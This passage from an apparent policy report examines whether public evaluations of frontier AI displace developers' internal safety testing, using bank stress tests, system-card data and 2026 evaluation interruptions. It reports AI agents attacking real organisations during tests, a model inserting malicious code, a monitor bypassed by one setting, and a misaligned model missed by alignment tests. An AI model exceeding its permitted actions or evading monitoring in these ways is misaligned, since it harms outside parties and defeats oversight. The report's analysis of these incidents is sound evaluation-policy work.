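The Federal Reserve has since changed its policy. Its *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) still described transparency as something to balance against the test's effectiveness. But banking groups had sued, and in a court filing that May the Fed agreed to disclose its stress-test models fully, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. In October its board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on disclosing them, GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports.

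Under the proposed timetable, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by October 15 of the year before each test, take comments for at least 30 days and publish final scenarios by February 15, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). It would publish full documentation of the models by May 15. The Federal Reserve (2025) accepted comments on the proposal until January 22, 2026.

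One governor, Michael Barr, dissented. In a statement on the Federal Reserve website, he predicted that banks would "invest less in their own risk management processes" and concentrate on managing to the published models and a narrow range of scenarios, which might erode their ability to find risks independently. Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* reports that senior members of two congressional committees later made a similar objection in a letter, comparing the new test to an "open-book exam".

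Barr's statement is the clearest official prediction of crowding-out in any industry discussed here, but it is only a prediction. The best test would be to compare each bank's own loss estimates with the regulator's over several years and see whether the two moved closer together after the regulator disclosed more. Similar estimates alone wouldn't show crowding-out, because two banks with similar loans should expect similar losses even if their models have nothing in common.

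The data for such a comparison have worsened. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* discusses an analysis of stress tests from 2015 to 2017, whose authors warned that very predictable results could lead banks to prepare for the test and neglect unusual risks. Nobody could repeat that analysis now. Since 2020 the test has used only one severe scenario, most banks take part only every second year, and most are less obliged to produce their own estimates. If banks do less modelling than they did in 2017, those rule changes may explain it better than anything the Federal Reserve has published.

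### How similar are these cases to AI testing?

Only a few companies build frontier models, much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people outside the company, and the company that made the model also runs the internal tests. The cases above share these features to different degrees.

| Case | Few companies | Harm to outsiders | Tester is also the producer | Measured effect on private research |
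|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and EDGAR | No | Little | No | Disputed, with more evidence of a fall |
| Analysts and EDGAR | No | Some, to their clients | No | Down 7% or up 9% |
| Managers and EDGAR | No | Some, to shareholders | Yes | None |
| Bank stress tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Bank stress tests are the only case with all three features, and nobody has measured crowding-out there. The measurements come from studies of investors and analysts, who differ from AI developers in ways that could make crowding-out either weaker or stronger. An investor who skips research risks their own money, while a developer that skips a test may leave most of any loss to others, so a public report could more easily lead it to stop testing. On the other hand, investors can sell shares in a company they don't understand, while a developer can't easily abandon a model it has spent heavily to train,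 so it has a stronger reason to keep looking for problems it could fix.

Having only a few companies changes the nature of the effect and makes it harder to measure. Chang and colleagues studied 2,158 pairs of companies. With only five pairs of AI developers that varied as much as those companies did, the estimate would be about 21 times less precise, which would make a 7% fall in testing impossible to detect.

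Economists can sometimes use companies' decisions to study how they gather information in small industries. Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, uses rational inattention to estimate how much US airlines learned about their likely profits before deciding whether to enter a market. Low-cost airlines gathered less precise information than others. Jeong didn't study a change in public information, so the result doesn't show whether crowding-out occurred. Airlines also make entry decisions in many markets, which provides plenty of data even with few companies, whereas an AI developer makes only a handful of major release decisions a year.

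## What does the record of AI developers show?

No published study seems to measure how public evaluation reports change the amount of internal testing that AI developers do. Measuring this directly would require comparing how much each developer tested for each hazard with and without the reports, and developers don't publish those figures. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes mostly from the tests that developers disclose, their responses to outside findings, and two interruptions to government evaluations in 2026.

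### Tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The cards cited an average of 4.7 internal evaluations and 2.2 external ones. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. If that money pays for the tests, those tests count as internal, and the true internal share is higher than 68%.

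Developers haven't handed most of their disclosed testing to outsiders. But the mapping can't show whether they would have done more if nobody had published any results. If a developer ran five tests when it would otherwise have run seven, its card would show only the five. The count also treats an automated quiz and a month of red-teaming as one evaluation each.

A card may also have only a sentence about an external evaluation whose results are otherwise private, so not every external evaluation in a card is a public evaluation report. Brundage and colleagues note that cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods. They also cite analyses in which the quality of reporting on outside audits has declined over time. If a newer card lists fewer tests, the developer might therefore have reported less rather than tested less.

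*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives counts for seven kinds of social impact. Half of 186 developer reports had nothing on the category with the most outside evaluations (1,388), and 92% had nothing on the category with no outside evaluations. Developers were thus more likely to cover the topic that outsiders covered most than the one outsiders didn't cover, which is the opposite of what simple crowding-out would produce. This is weak evidence, because some topics are easier to measure or interest everybody, and social impacts are a different subject from dangerous capabilities.

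### Responses to outside findings

The best evidence on how developers use outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

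They then checked whether the company had responded to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

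A developer could have responded to many of the 154 findings without meeting this standard. For example, OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's private report would count as a documented response only if OpenAI had also described it and credited SecureBio. A developer may have fixed a problem quietly because describing a new filter could help attackers or admitting a flaw could cause legal trouble. It may have already known about the flaw and seen no reason to credit the outsider. Or it may have replaced the model soon after and tested the new one more carefully.

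The study's figure is therefore compatible with very different rates of response. The researchers found a response to 14% of the 179 findings. They would have found the same 14% if developers had responded to half of the findings but documented and credited only 28% of those responses, or if developers had responded to only one in seven and documented and credited every response.

If developers really ignored most outside findings, published results would rarely lead them to do less internal testing, and alarming results would rarely lead them to do more. But the study counts mitigations, and a developer can change its testing without changing its model. A developer that reran a worrying test ten times and decided the problem was minor would have done more internal testing because of the report, but the study would record no response. The 179 findings are all adverse, so they wouldn't include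 a case in which a developer read a reassuring result and cancelled its own test.

The effect of fear of exposure is also hard to detect in this kind of data, because a developer that fixes a flaw before an evaluator finds it leaves no adverse finding to count. But companies seem to have been able to leave most adverse findings without a visible response, which suggests that exposure harms them less than one might hope. On balance, the study is some evidence against a large effect in either direction, but mainly for reports on the developer's own models.

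### Tests that developers leave to others

The clearest case of a developer leaving tests to someone else concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations internally. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, had been testing Anthropic's models since February 2024. To protect sensitive information, the agency gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic didn't publish.

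Anthropic delegated this work to a confidential tester. That is substitution, but publication can't have caused it, because there was no public report. Anthropic would also have struggled to write good tests without classified knowledge, so it might have done little nuclear testing even without the agency's help.

If the developer would have skipped its own test even if the outsider had given it the same results privately, the cause is delegation rather than publication. In that case, keeping results secret would not restore internal testing.

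Some evaluation arrangements are partly public and partly confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses contracts with an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of findings it dislikes. The developer still learns of those findings, but its rivals don't. If those rivals took the published reports at face value, they would underestimate how often such tests find problems, and might do too little testing themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* avoided this problem because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR noted that some supporting context had been removed from the report without publicly marking each omission.

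Developers also borrow test materials from outsiders. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some of the biological tests in OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5. One was a set of virology problems from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Another adapted laboratory questions from FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science. A third tested practical know-how with questions from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Borrowing these questions did not give OpenAI results for GPT-5, so it still had to run the tests on its own model.

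This kind of borrowing makes testing cheaper, so it probably leads to more of it. But if developers all relied on the same public questions, they could miss the same dangers and learn less from their tests. The Federal Reserve feared a similar problem with banks that copied its models.

No developer seems to have said that it dropped a test because of a public evaluation report. In May 2026, OpenAI described outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. Neither fact is strong evidence that published results don't reduce developers' own testing, because a company would gain little by announcing that it had tested less. The lack of examples is more informative about whole categories of test, like Anthropic's nuclear evaluations, because readers would notice if they were missing from a system card. It is almost uninformative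 about smaller cuts, such as a red team stopping after three weeks instead of four.

### Findings that led to more testing

There are also few documented cases of crowding-in. One possible case is Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. On July 17, 2026, NIST published an evaluation of its GLM-5.2 model. NIST found the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to do more security checks and strengthen the safeguards.

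Public scrutiny may have led to more testing, but the timing fits other explanations at least as well. Z.ai had good reason to check the new model carefully, since it was advertising the model's skill at cybersecurity and several AI agents had attacked real systems that summer. Z.ai doesn't appear to have credited NIST's report for the delay.

OpenAI's extra checks in August 2026 have a clearer cause. The company said it acted after its advanced models had hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, at least twice. DIGIT reports that OpenAI slowed the training of its models for two weeks, held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), expanded its monitoring, and added safety checks that must come before larger training tests. Alarming news can therefore lead a developer to test more, but these were real incidents, which are harder to dismiss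 than a score in a report.

A finding can also lead an evaluator to run new tests. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute described how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a test. By September 28 the institute had published an evaluation of a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for the same kind of behaviour. It reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the institute paid for this evaluation, which might even have replaced a similar test if OpenAI had been about to run one.

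### Less time for testing

Developers seem to be allowing less time for testing before a release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers had six months with GPT-4. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition and pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had made shorter periods possible. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that companies were relying more on outside evaluators but often gave them little time, which is consistent with this trend.

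Testing time per release is a poor measure of total testing, because developers now release models more often. If a developer goes from testing two models a year for 12 weeks each to testing six for three weeks each, its testing time per release falls by 75%, but its total testing time falls by only 25%. If AI systems do much of the testing, the developer may be running far more tests than before.

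Competition, automation and crowding-out should affect testing in different ways. Competition should shorten testing for every hazard, at least for models that are close to a rival's. Automation should reduce staff hours but not the number of tests or the computing they use. Crowding-out should mainly reduce tests for hazards that public reports cover, such as standard cyber capabilities. The reported cuts in testing time weren't limited to particular hazards, so they look more like the effects of competition and automation than of crowding-out.

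The range of testing that developers promise has probably grown over the same period. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A developer can promise to check for more hazards and then spend less time on each, so neither trend alone shows how much developers learn about their models. The deadlines are also an obvious explanation for the new promises, even if public reports had no influence.

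### The American halt

If public reports displace internal testing, developers should test more when the reports stop. The US government created a possible test of this in June 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that administration officials had told the American centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Senator Budd's (2026) letter to the administration dates the story to June 9, so officials gave the instruction by then.

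Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the newspaper's account. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. In principle, the halt is a good test because it removed publication and left the testing in place.

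The centre still published some work after the halt. NIST's list includes three of its model evaluations from that period, although ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The three evaluations cover the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The evaluation of GLM-5.2 came out less than six weeks after the newspaper's story.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on July 23, uses American models only as a comparison. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a benchmark of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. These averages combine several companies'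 models, so each company can learn very little from them about its own.

The reports on Chinese models also covered less than before. In an August 13 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Khanna (2026) asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing those results. He also asked why officials had blocked the centre from publishing assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

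The halt may have changed very little for American developers, because the centre was already publishing hardly any information about their models. In the year before the halt, its published evaluations of named models mainly covered DeepSeek's, and its joint test of OpenAI's o1 with the UK institute dates from December 2024. American developers might still have changed their plans if they had expected the centre to publish more in future, but nobody outside the companies knows what they expected.

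Confidential government testing was growing at the same time. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. The June order also set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

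If the agency does share them, developers have a reason to cut their own cyber testing, while the lack of public reports gives them a reason to increase it. The two effects could cancel out. Someone who saw no change in internal testing might conclude that public reports don't matter, when confidential results had taken their place.

### The pause at the UK institute

On July 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed data leaving its systems during a cyber test, which led to the institute's pause. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber filters. Across 10 of the runs, the institute counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

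The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, stopped related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It kept its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold while it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. On October 1, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the first phase of this work was complete and that most evaluation activity could resume that week. The pause therefore lasted about nine weeks for most of the affected tests.

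The institute continued other work, publishing its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in simulations three days before the announcement and two studies on biological AI tools later in October. Other evaluators also kept publishing during both interruptions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on GPT-5.6 Sol from June 26 and one on Claude Opus 5.5 from September 22, each produced in partnership with the developer. Because public reports never stopped entirely, a comparison could measure only the effect of losing some of them.

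The gap in the institute's published results was longer than the pause in testing. It didn't publish results for American models on its cyber ranges (simulated networks) again until December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026). Lack of access may be part of the reason. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that when the two companies launched new models on September 22, the White House had asked them not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

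Unlike the American halt, the UK pause stopped testing as well as publication. Anthropic and OpenAI lost both the institute's private and public findings on cyber risks. A rise in their own cyber testing could be a response to either loss or to the incident itself, since their models had just attacked real people.

### A before-and-after comparison

A researcher with access to developers' records could still learn something from the two interruptions by comparing how cyber and biological testing changed at the same company. The UK pause applied mainly to cyber evaluations, so biological testing can serve as a rough guide to what would have happened without it. Comparing total internal testing before and after would be less informative because testing was probably growing anyway.

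Suppose a developer spent 1,000 hours on cyber testing and 800 on biological testing in the three months before the pause, then 1,300 and 1,000 in the three months after it began. Cyber testing grew by 30% and biological testing by 25%, so the relative change is 1.30/1.25 − 1, or 4%. If there is crowding-out, this number should be positive, because developers would do more of their own cyber testing when outsiders provide less. A negative number would suggest that developers had been testing partly because they expected the institute to check.

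This comparison fails if both kinds of testing draw on the same staff. If a team of fixed size moved 100 hours from biological to cyber testing during the pause, cyber testing would rise relative to biological testing even though the total stayed the same, so the researcher should also report the total. Staff hours don't capture automated attacks, so the records would also need to include the computing used, the number of separate tests and the model version.

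NIST stopped publishing reports about American models but continued to publish them about Chinese ones, so a researcher could also compare internal testing at American and Chinese developers. However, almost everything else differed between the two groups in the summer of 2026, including the executive order.

The order was one of many events that could have changed internal testing at about the same time. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By early August, the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

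| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on internal cyber testing |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | New agreements for confidential US testing | Down, if the government shares its results |
| June 2 | Executive order asks for access before release | Up, if developers check models before handing them over |
| By June 9 | US halt in published reports | Up under crowding-out |
| Mid-June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Up at Anthropic |
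| July 28 | Incident at the UK institute, and start of its pause | Up because of the incident, and up under crowding-out |
| By August 4 | Voluntary US framework for hacking tests | Up or down |
| August | OpenAI adds safety checks after its own incidents | Up at OpenAI |
| September 22 | Anthropic and OpenAI launch new models | Up before the launch |

Most of these events would have increased cyber testing whether or not crowding-out exists, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably exaggerate crowding-out. Comparing cyber with biological testing doesn't solve this, because the incidents and the new US tests were mostly about hacking.

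The return of public reports could help identify the cause. If internal cyber testing rose when the UK reports stopped and fell again after December 1, a steady trend or a single incident would be a less likely explanation. The type of cyber test could also help. If the reports had been crowding out internal testing, developers should have run more tests like the institute's, such as attacks on simulated networks, once the reports stopped. Fear of another incident should instead have led to more tests of whether agents stay within their instructions, which the institute's published work had covered much less before July.

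The small number of companies is harder to fix. Suppose the ratio of cyber to biological testing normally varies by about 20% from one release to the next, for reasons unrelated to public reports. With five developers and one release each before and after, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With only Anthropic and OpenAI, the margin would be about 39 points. The comparison could detect a very large drop in testing or a doubling, but not the modest changes that seem more likely.

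The pause may also have been too short to matter. A company that expected the UK reports to return in the autumn had no reason to hire more testers in August, and it would already have planned most of the tests for its September models. Its response might appear only in the testing of models it released months later, after the reports were back.

Monthly records from every major developer would improve the estimate, and an evaluator with confidential access could collect them. METR ran risk assessment exercises from February to March 2026 and from August to October. The first came before both interruptions, and the second overlapped with the UK pause. METR hasn't published internal testing hours from either. In its next exercise, it could ask developers for their records back to January 2026, separately for cyber and biological testing, and publish only the combined changes so that no company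 had to reveal its own budget.

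## Would less internal testing be a loss, and how could publication limit it?

Public reports could reduce internal testing and still do more good than harm. In the one-hazard example with no rivals, a half-bit report saves the developer 0.087 in testing costs and leaves its safeguards as good as before. The safeguards improve only once public precision passes 8. If the evaluator pays the same price for information, producing the half-bit report also costs 0.087, so publication only shifts the cost from the developer to the evaluator. Publication saves money overall if several developers can use the same result.

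### Harm to outsiders

Suppose each unit of squared error causes a loss of 1 for the developer and 3 for outsiders. The best amount of testing for society would reduce the variance to 0.031, which takes one bit more than the developer chooses. Outsiders lose 0.375 on average with or without a half-bit report, so the report doesn't add to the harm they suffer because the developer tests too little.

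Outsiders lose if publication reduces the developer's total knowledge. In the earlier example where a fixed cost of 0.1 led the developer to close its testing programme after a half-bit report, the developer saved 0.148 in total. But the variance doubled, so outsiders' expected loss would rise from 0.375 to 0.75, and that increase of 0.375 is much more than the developer saved.

Outsiders can also use the report. Suppose a hospital must decide how closely to supervise its staff's use of the model. It faces the same hazard and the same loss from errors as the developer, but it can't run its own tests. The half-bit report reduces the variance of its estimate of the hazard from 0.5 to 0.25. That gain of 0.25 is almost three times what the developer saves on testing, and other customers could gain as much.

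The hospital's gain depends on how much the developer already tells its customers. If the developer published all its results and customers believed them, the hospital's variance would be 0.125 with or without the report. Real system cards leave out a lot, so public reports probably help customers even when they lead developers to do less internal testing.

### Ui's welfare results

Ui measures welfare in the game between rivals as

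W = ζD + ηV − C.

Here C is the cost of private information, D (dispersion) is how much individual developers' safeguards vary around the average, and V (volatility) is how much the average itself varies. The weights ζ (zeta) and η (eta) depend on what society cares about. Volatility can be good because society wants stronger average safeguards when the hazard is greater. Dispersion can also be good if it comes from developers acting on what they have learned.

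As long as public precision is below 2β²/λ, a better report reduces welfare only if

ζ − (1 − 2α)η/(1 − α)² > 1/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side reflects the saving on testing. It is very large when γ is close to 1, so a report is most likely to help when developers would otherwise test a lot.

In the investment game, a firm's return depends on the unknown state and on how much other firms invest, and welfare is the firms' total profit. Both weights are then 1. Better public information can reduce total profit only if α is above 1/2 and precision is in the range where there are several equilibria.

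Morris and Shin's beauty contest is closer to a choice of safeguards. Each player aims for rA + (1 − r)θ, so α = r, but welfare depends only on how far each action is from θ. Ui finds that better public information can reduce welfare if r is above about 0.38. This threshold applies when squared errors have a weight of 1 − r, as they do for the players. With a weight of 1, the threshold is about 0.29.

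Harm to outsiders lowers the threshold further. If society gives squared errors a weight of K, a better report can reduce welfare when

r > 1 − √(K/(K + 1)).

With K = 4, this is only about 0.11. The table shows an example with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.0625, so developers still stop testing at a precision of 8. The last two columns add the testing cost to the weighted error, so lower numbers are better.

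| Public precision | Expected squared error | Cost of testing | Total loss, K = 1 | Total loss, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no report) | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.120 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.102 | 0.244 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 |

With K = 1, the half-bit report lowers the total loss because it saves more on testing than it adds in errors. With K = 4, the same report raises the total loss slightly, and a report of precision 8 more than doubles it. Even a report of precision 16 is worse than none.

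Ui finds that full disclosure is best in both games, but full disclosure means telling everyone the exact value of θ, which no evaluator can do. With K = 4, a report that ends private testing is better than no report only if its precision exceeds about 17.

Ui also proves that withholding everything is never optimal under an entropy cost if people initially know little enough, because their testing costs would be enormous. The benefit of publishing can still be very small. In the K = 4 column, the best report that leaves developers testing raises precision from 2 to only about 2.3 and reduces the total loss by less than 0.001. Under the Fisher cost, testing costs have an upper limit, so the possible saving is smaller and withholding everything can be optimal for some values of ζ and η.

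A government rarely knows what testing costs a developer. In the companion paper, Ui therefore considers a policymaker who judges each level of disclosure by the worst case over a wide range of possible costs. If η is positive, a better report always improves that worst case. This is a weaker argument for publishing than it seems, because in the beauty contest the worst case is one where testing is so expensive that nobody does any. The report then has no testing to displace, so we can infer little from the result about the harm from crowding-out.

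These results don't settle what an AI institute should do. The welfare function can include harm to outsiders, but nobody has estimated the weights for AI, and a quadratic loss penalizes overly strict safeguards as much as overly weak ones. The function also leaves out attackers who read the report. The answer also depends heavily on the slope α, which is more likely to be positive for misuse than for accidents, so reports on cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve the most care.

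### When to publish

An evaluator could wait to publish until the developer has committed to its own results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to describe evaluations, mentions using a hash, a short code computed from a document. A developer could publish the hash of its results while keeping the results private, and anyone who saw them later could check that they hadn't changed. The paper also recommends a timeline of who received results and when. These tools are meant to address selective reporting, but they could also show whether a developer had done its own testing before it saw anyone else's results.

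The main problem is that a developer can run very few tests and commit to those results. If it expects a good report from the evaluator before it has to set its safeguards, it has less reason to test, even if it must commit to its own results first. The evaluator could avoid this by waiting until the safeguards are final, but then the report would come too late to improve them. A commitment would probably help only if somebody later compared the developer's results with the evaluator's and published the comparison.

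Evaluators can also give their findings to the developer before publishing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends this, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate version in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The developer would document its fix, and the evaluator would test again, including for new problems the fix may have caused. A separate panel of experts would examine technical disputes, and unresolved problems would stay visible in the record.

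Early access gives the developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but it also gives the developer less reason to fear exposure. In the earlier example, where outside evaluators found 60% of serious flaws, an internal test prevented 0.24 units of harm to the developer's reputation on average. If early access let the developer avoid 80% of that harm without the test, the test would prevent only 0.048 units. The evaluator could preserve more of the incentive to test internally by publishing both the original flaw and the fix, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

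Developers may also press evaluators to soften their findings. Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

### What to test

Publishing a report can't reduce a developer's testing for a hazard if the developer wasn't going to test for it. In the one-hazard example, a developer that bears only a quarter of the loss does no testing, so a half-bit report halves the variance from 0.5 to 0.25. Public evaluators would therefore do the most good, for a given effort, by testing for hazards that developers neglect.

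Kalkar and colleagues think plans for independent verification focus too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harms from the products built on them. In their example, a model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests three neglected subjects inside AI companies: how they monitor their own AI agents, what they let those agents do, and whether their models stay aligned throughout training.

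Hazards are often neglected because they are hard to test. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should admit when no reliable method exists, and that a finding about one use of a model shouldn't automatically apply to another. An evaluator might then need dozens of studies to cover one model's uses. If evaluators avoided every hazard that developers already test, nobody would check the developers' claims. The American centre's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro was useful largely because DeepSeek had published its own scores.

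### Reporting on internal testing itself

An evaluator could test the model and also report on how well the developer tests it. A developer that tested less would then get a worse report, so publication would give it a reason to test more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators read the developer's test records, which may show that its attacks on the model were weak or that it left parts of a system untested.

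Some findings of this kind already exist. When METR worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, it found that one monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting routed an agent's activity around the monitor. In another case, Anthropic's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", although it was very willing to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

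Rating published policies is an alternative that takes fewer resources. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 43% for the transparency of its evaluation results, and noted that it hadn't committed to sharing evaluation reports with the public. But such a rating measures what a company promises, so it could improve without the company running any more tests.

Hosting evaluators has costs, and it isn't certain how much they would see. Staff may hold back when an evaluator is present, and a company that knows the date of a review can prepare for it. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation will turn into a checklist, and that evaluators will be too close to the companies because evaluators and company staff come from the same small pool of people.

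Money is another source of bias. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose which agency rated their securities, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI developers will also shop around for lenient evaluators. They propose that an independent fund assign and pay the evaluators. Even with these problems, reporting on internal testing seems the most promising way to limit crowding-out, because it rewards developers for the testing that publication might otherwise displace.

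### Keeping the test secret

If a developer knows which hazard a test covers but not exactly what the test contains, it has to study the hazard rather than prepare for that particular test. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends that supervisors be open about past checks but change their methods without warning. Its example is Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen's cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Occasional road tests could have exposed this.

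*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) applies a similar idea to bank stress tests. A regulator that knows the right level of risk for a bank can keep enough of its model secret to make the bank choose that level, without having to fail the bank. This might explain why most banks pass. The paper cites Leitner and Williams (2023), who found that regulators gain from disclosing some information when they can choose the pass mark, so complete secrecy isn't necessarily best.

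Secrecy also makes a test harder to check and to learn from. An evaluator could partly address this by publishing old questions once it has replaced them. It could also give a developer the details of that developer's model failures in confidence, although the developer might then fix only those examples.

### Requiring a minimum

A legal minimum for internal testing limits crowding-out directly. If the developer in the one-hazard example must do its usual one bit of testing before it reads a half-bit report, the variance falls to 0.1 instead of staying at 0.125, but testing costs 0.087 more than it would without the rule. The rule is worth its cost if each unit of squared error costs society more than about 3.5, so it would waste money on minor hazards but could be well worth it for catastrophic ones.

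The European Code of Practice comes closest to such a minimum. American proposals have mostly been about outside assessment. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require licensed outside bodies to assess large developers every six months. Unless a law like this also required internal testing, a developer could respond to the outside assessments by doing less testing itself.

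Since a regulator can't easily measure how informative a test is, a developer could meet a minimum number of tests by running cheap ones that it expects to pass. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to set minimum requirements for outside evaluations and add more only as reliable methods become available. The same caution would make sense for internal tests, but the minimum would then start low for the hazards that people understand least.

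### Should governments withhold results?

Fears of misuse, including misuse of Anthropic's Mythos, prompted the American halt in June, according to Gizmodo. That month's executive order also aims to protect American technology from foreign adversaries, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting evaluation transcripts or restricting who can read the riskiest reports, to keep hazardous details from attackers. Even a simple ranking could help an attacker, because it shows which model is easiest to misuse.

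In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd's office acknowledged serious security concerns but asked the government to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The office wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. It also reports that some critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, now that its officials informally report to a White House office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* criticises American vetting of AI models for having little influence on what happens.

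The administration has kept more than dangerous details secret. It refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A general description of the framework seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks, unfixed flaws and test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide which hazards the government tested and roughly what it found.

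As a compromise, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report, and a company using the model would receive the findings relevant to its own use. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Rival developers could hardly use this statement in place of their own tests, so publishing it should do little to reduce their testing. But customers who had only the statement would learn less than from a detailed report.

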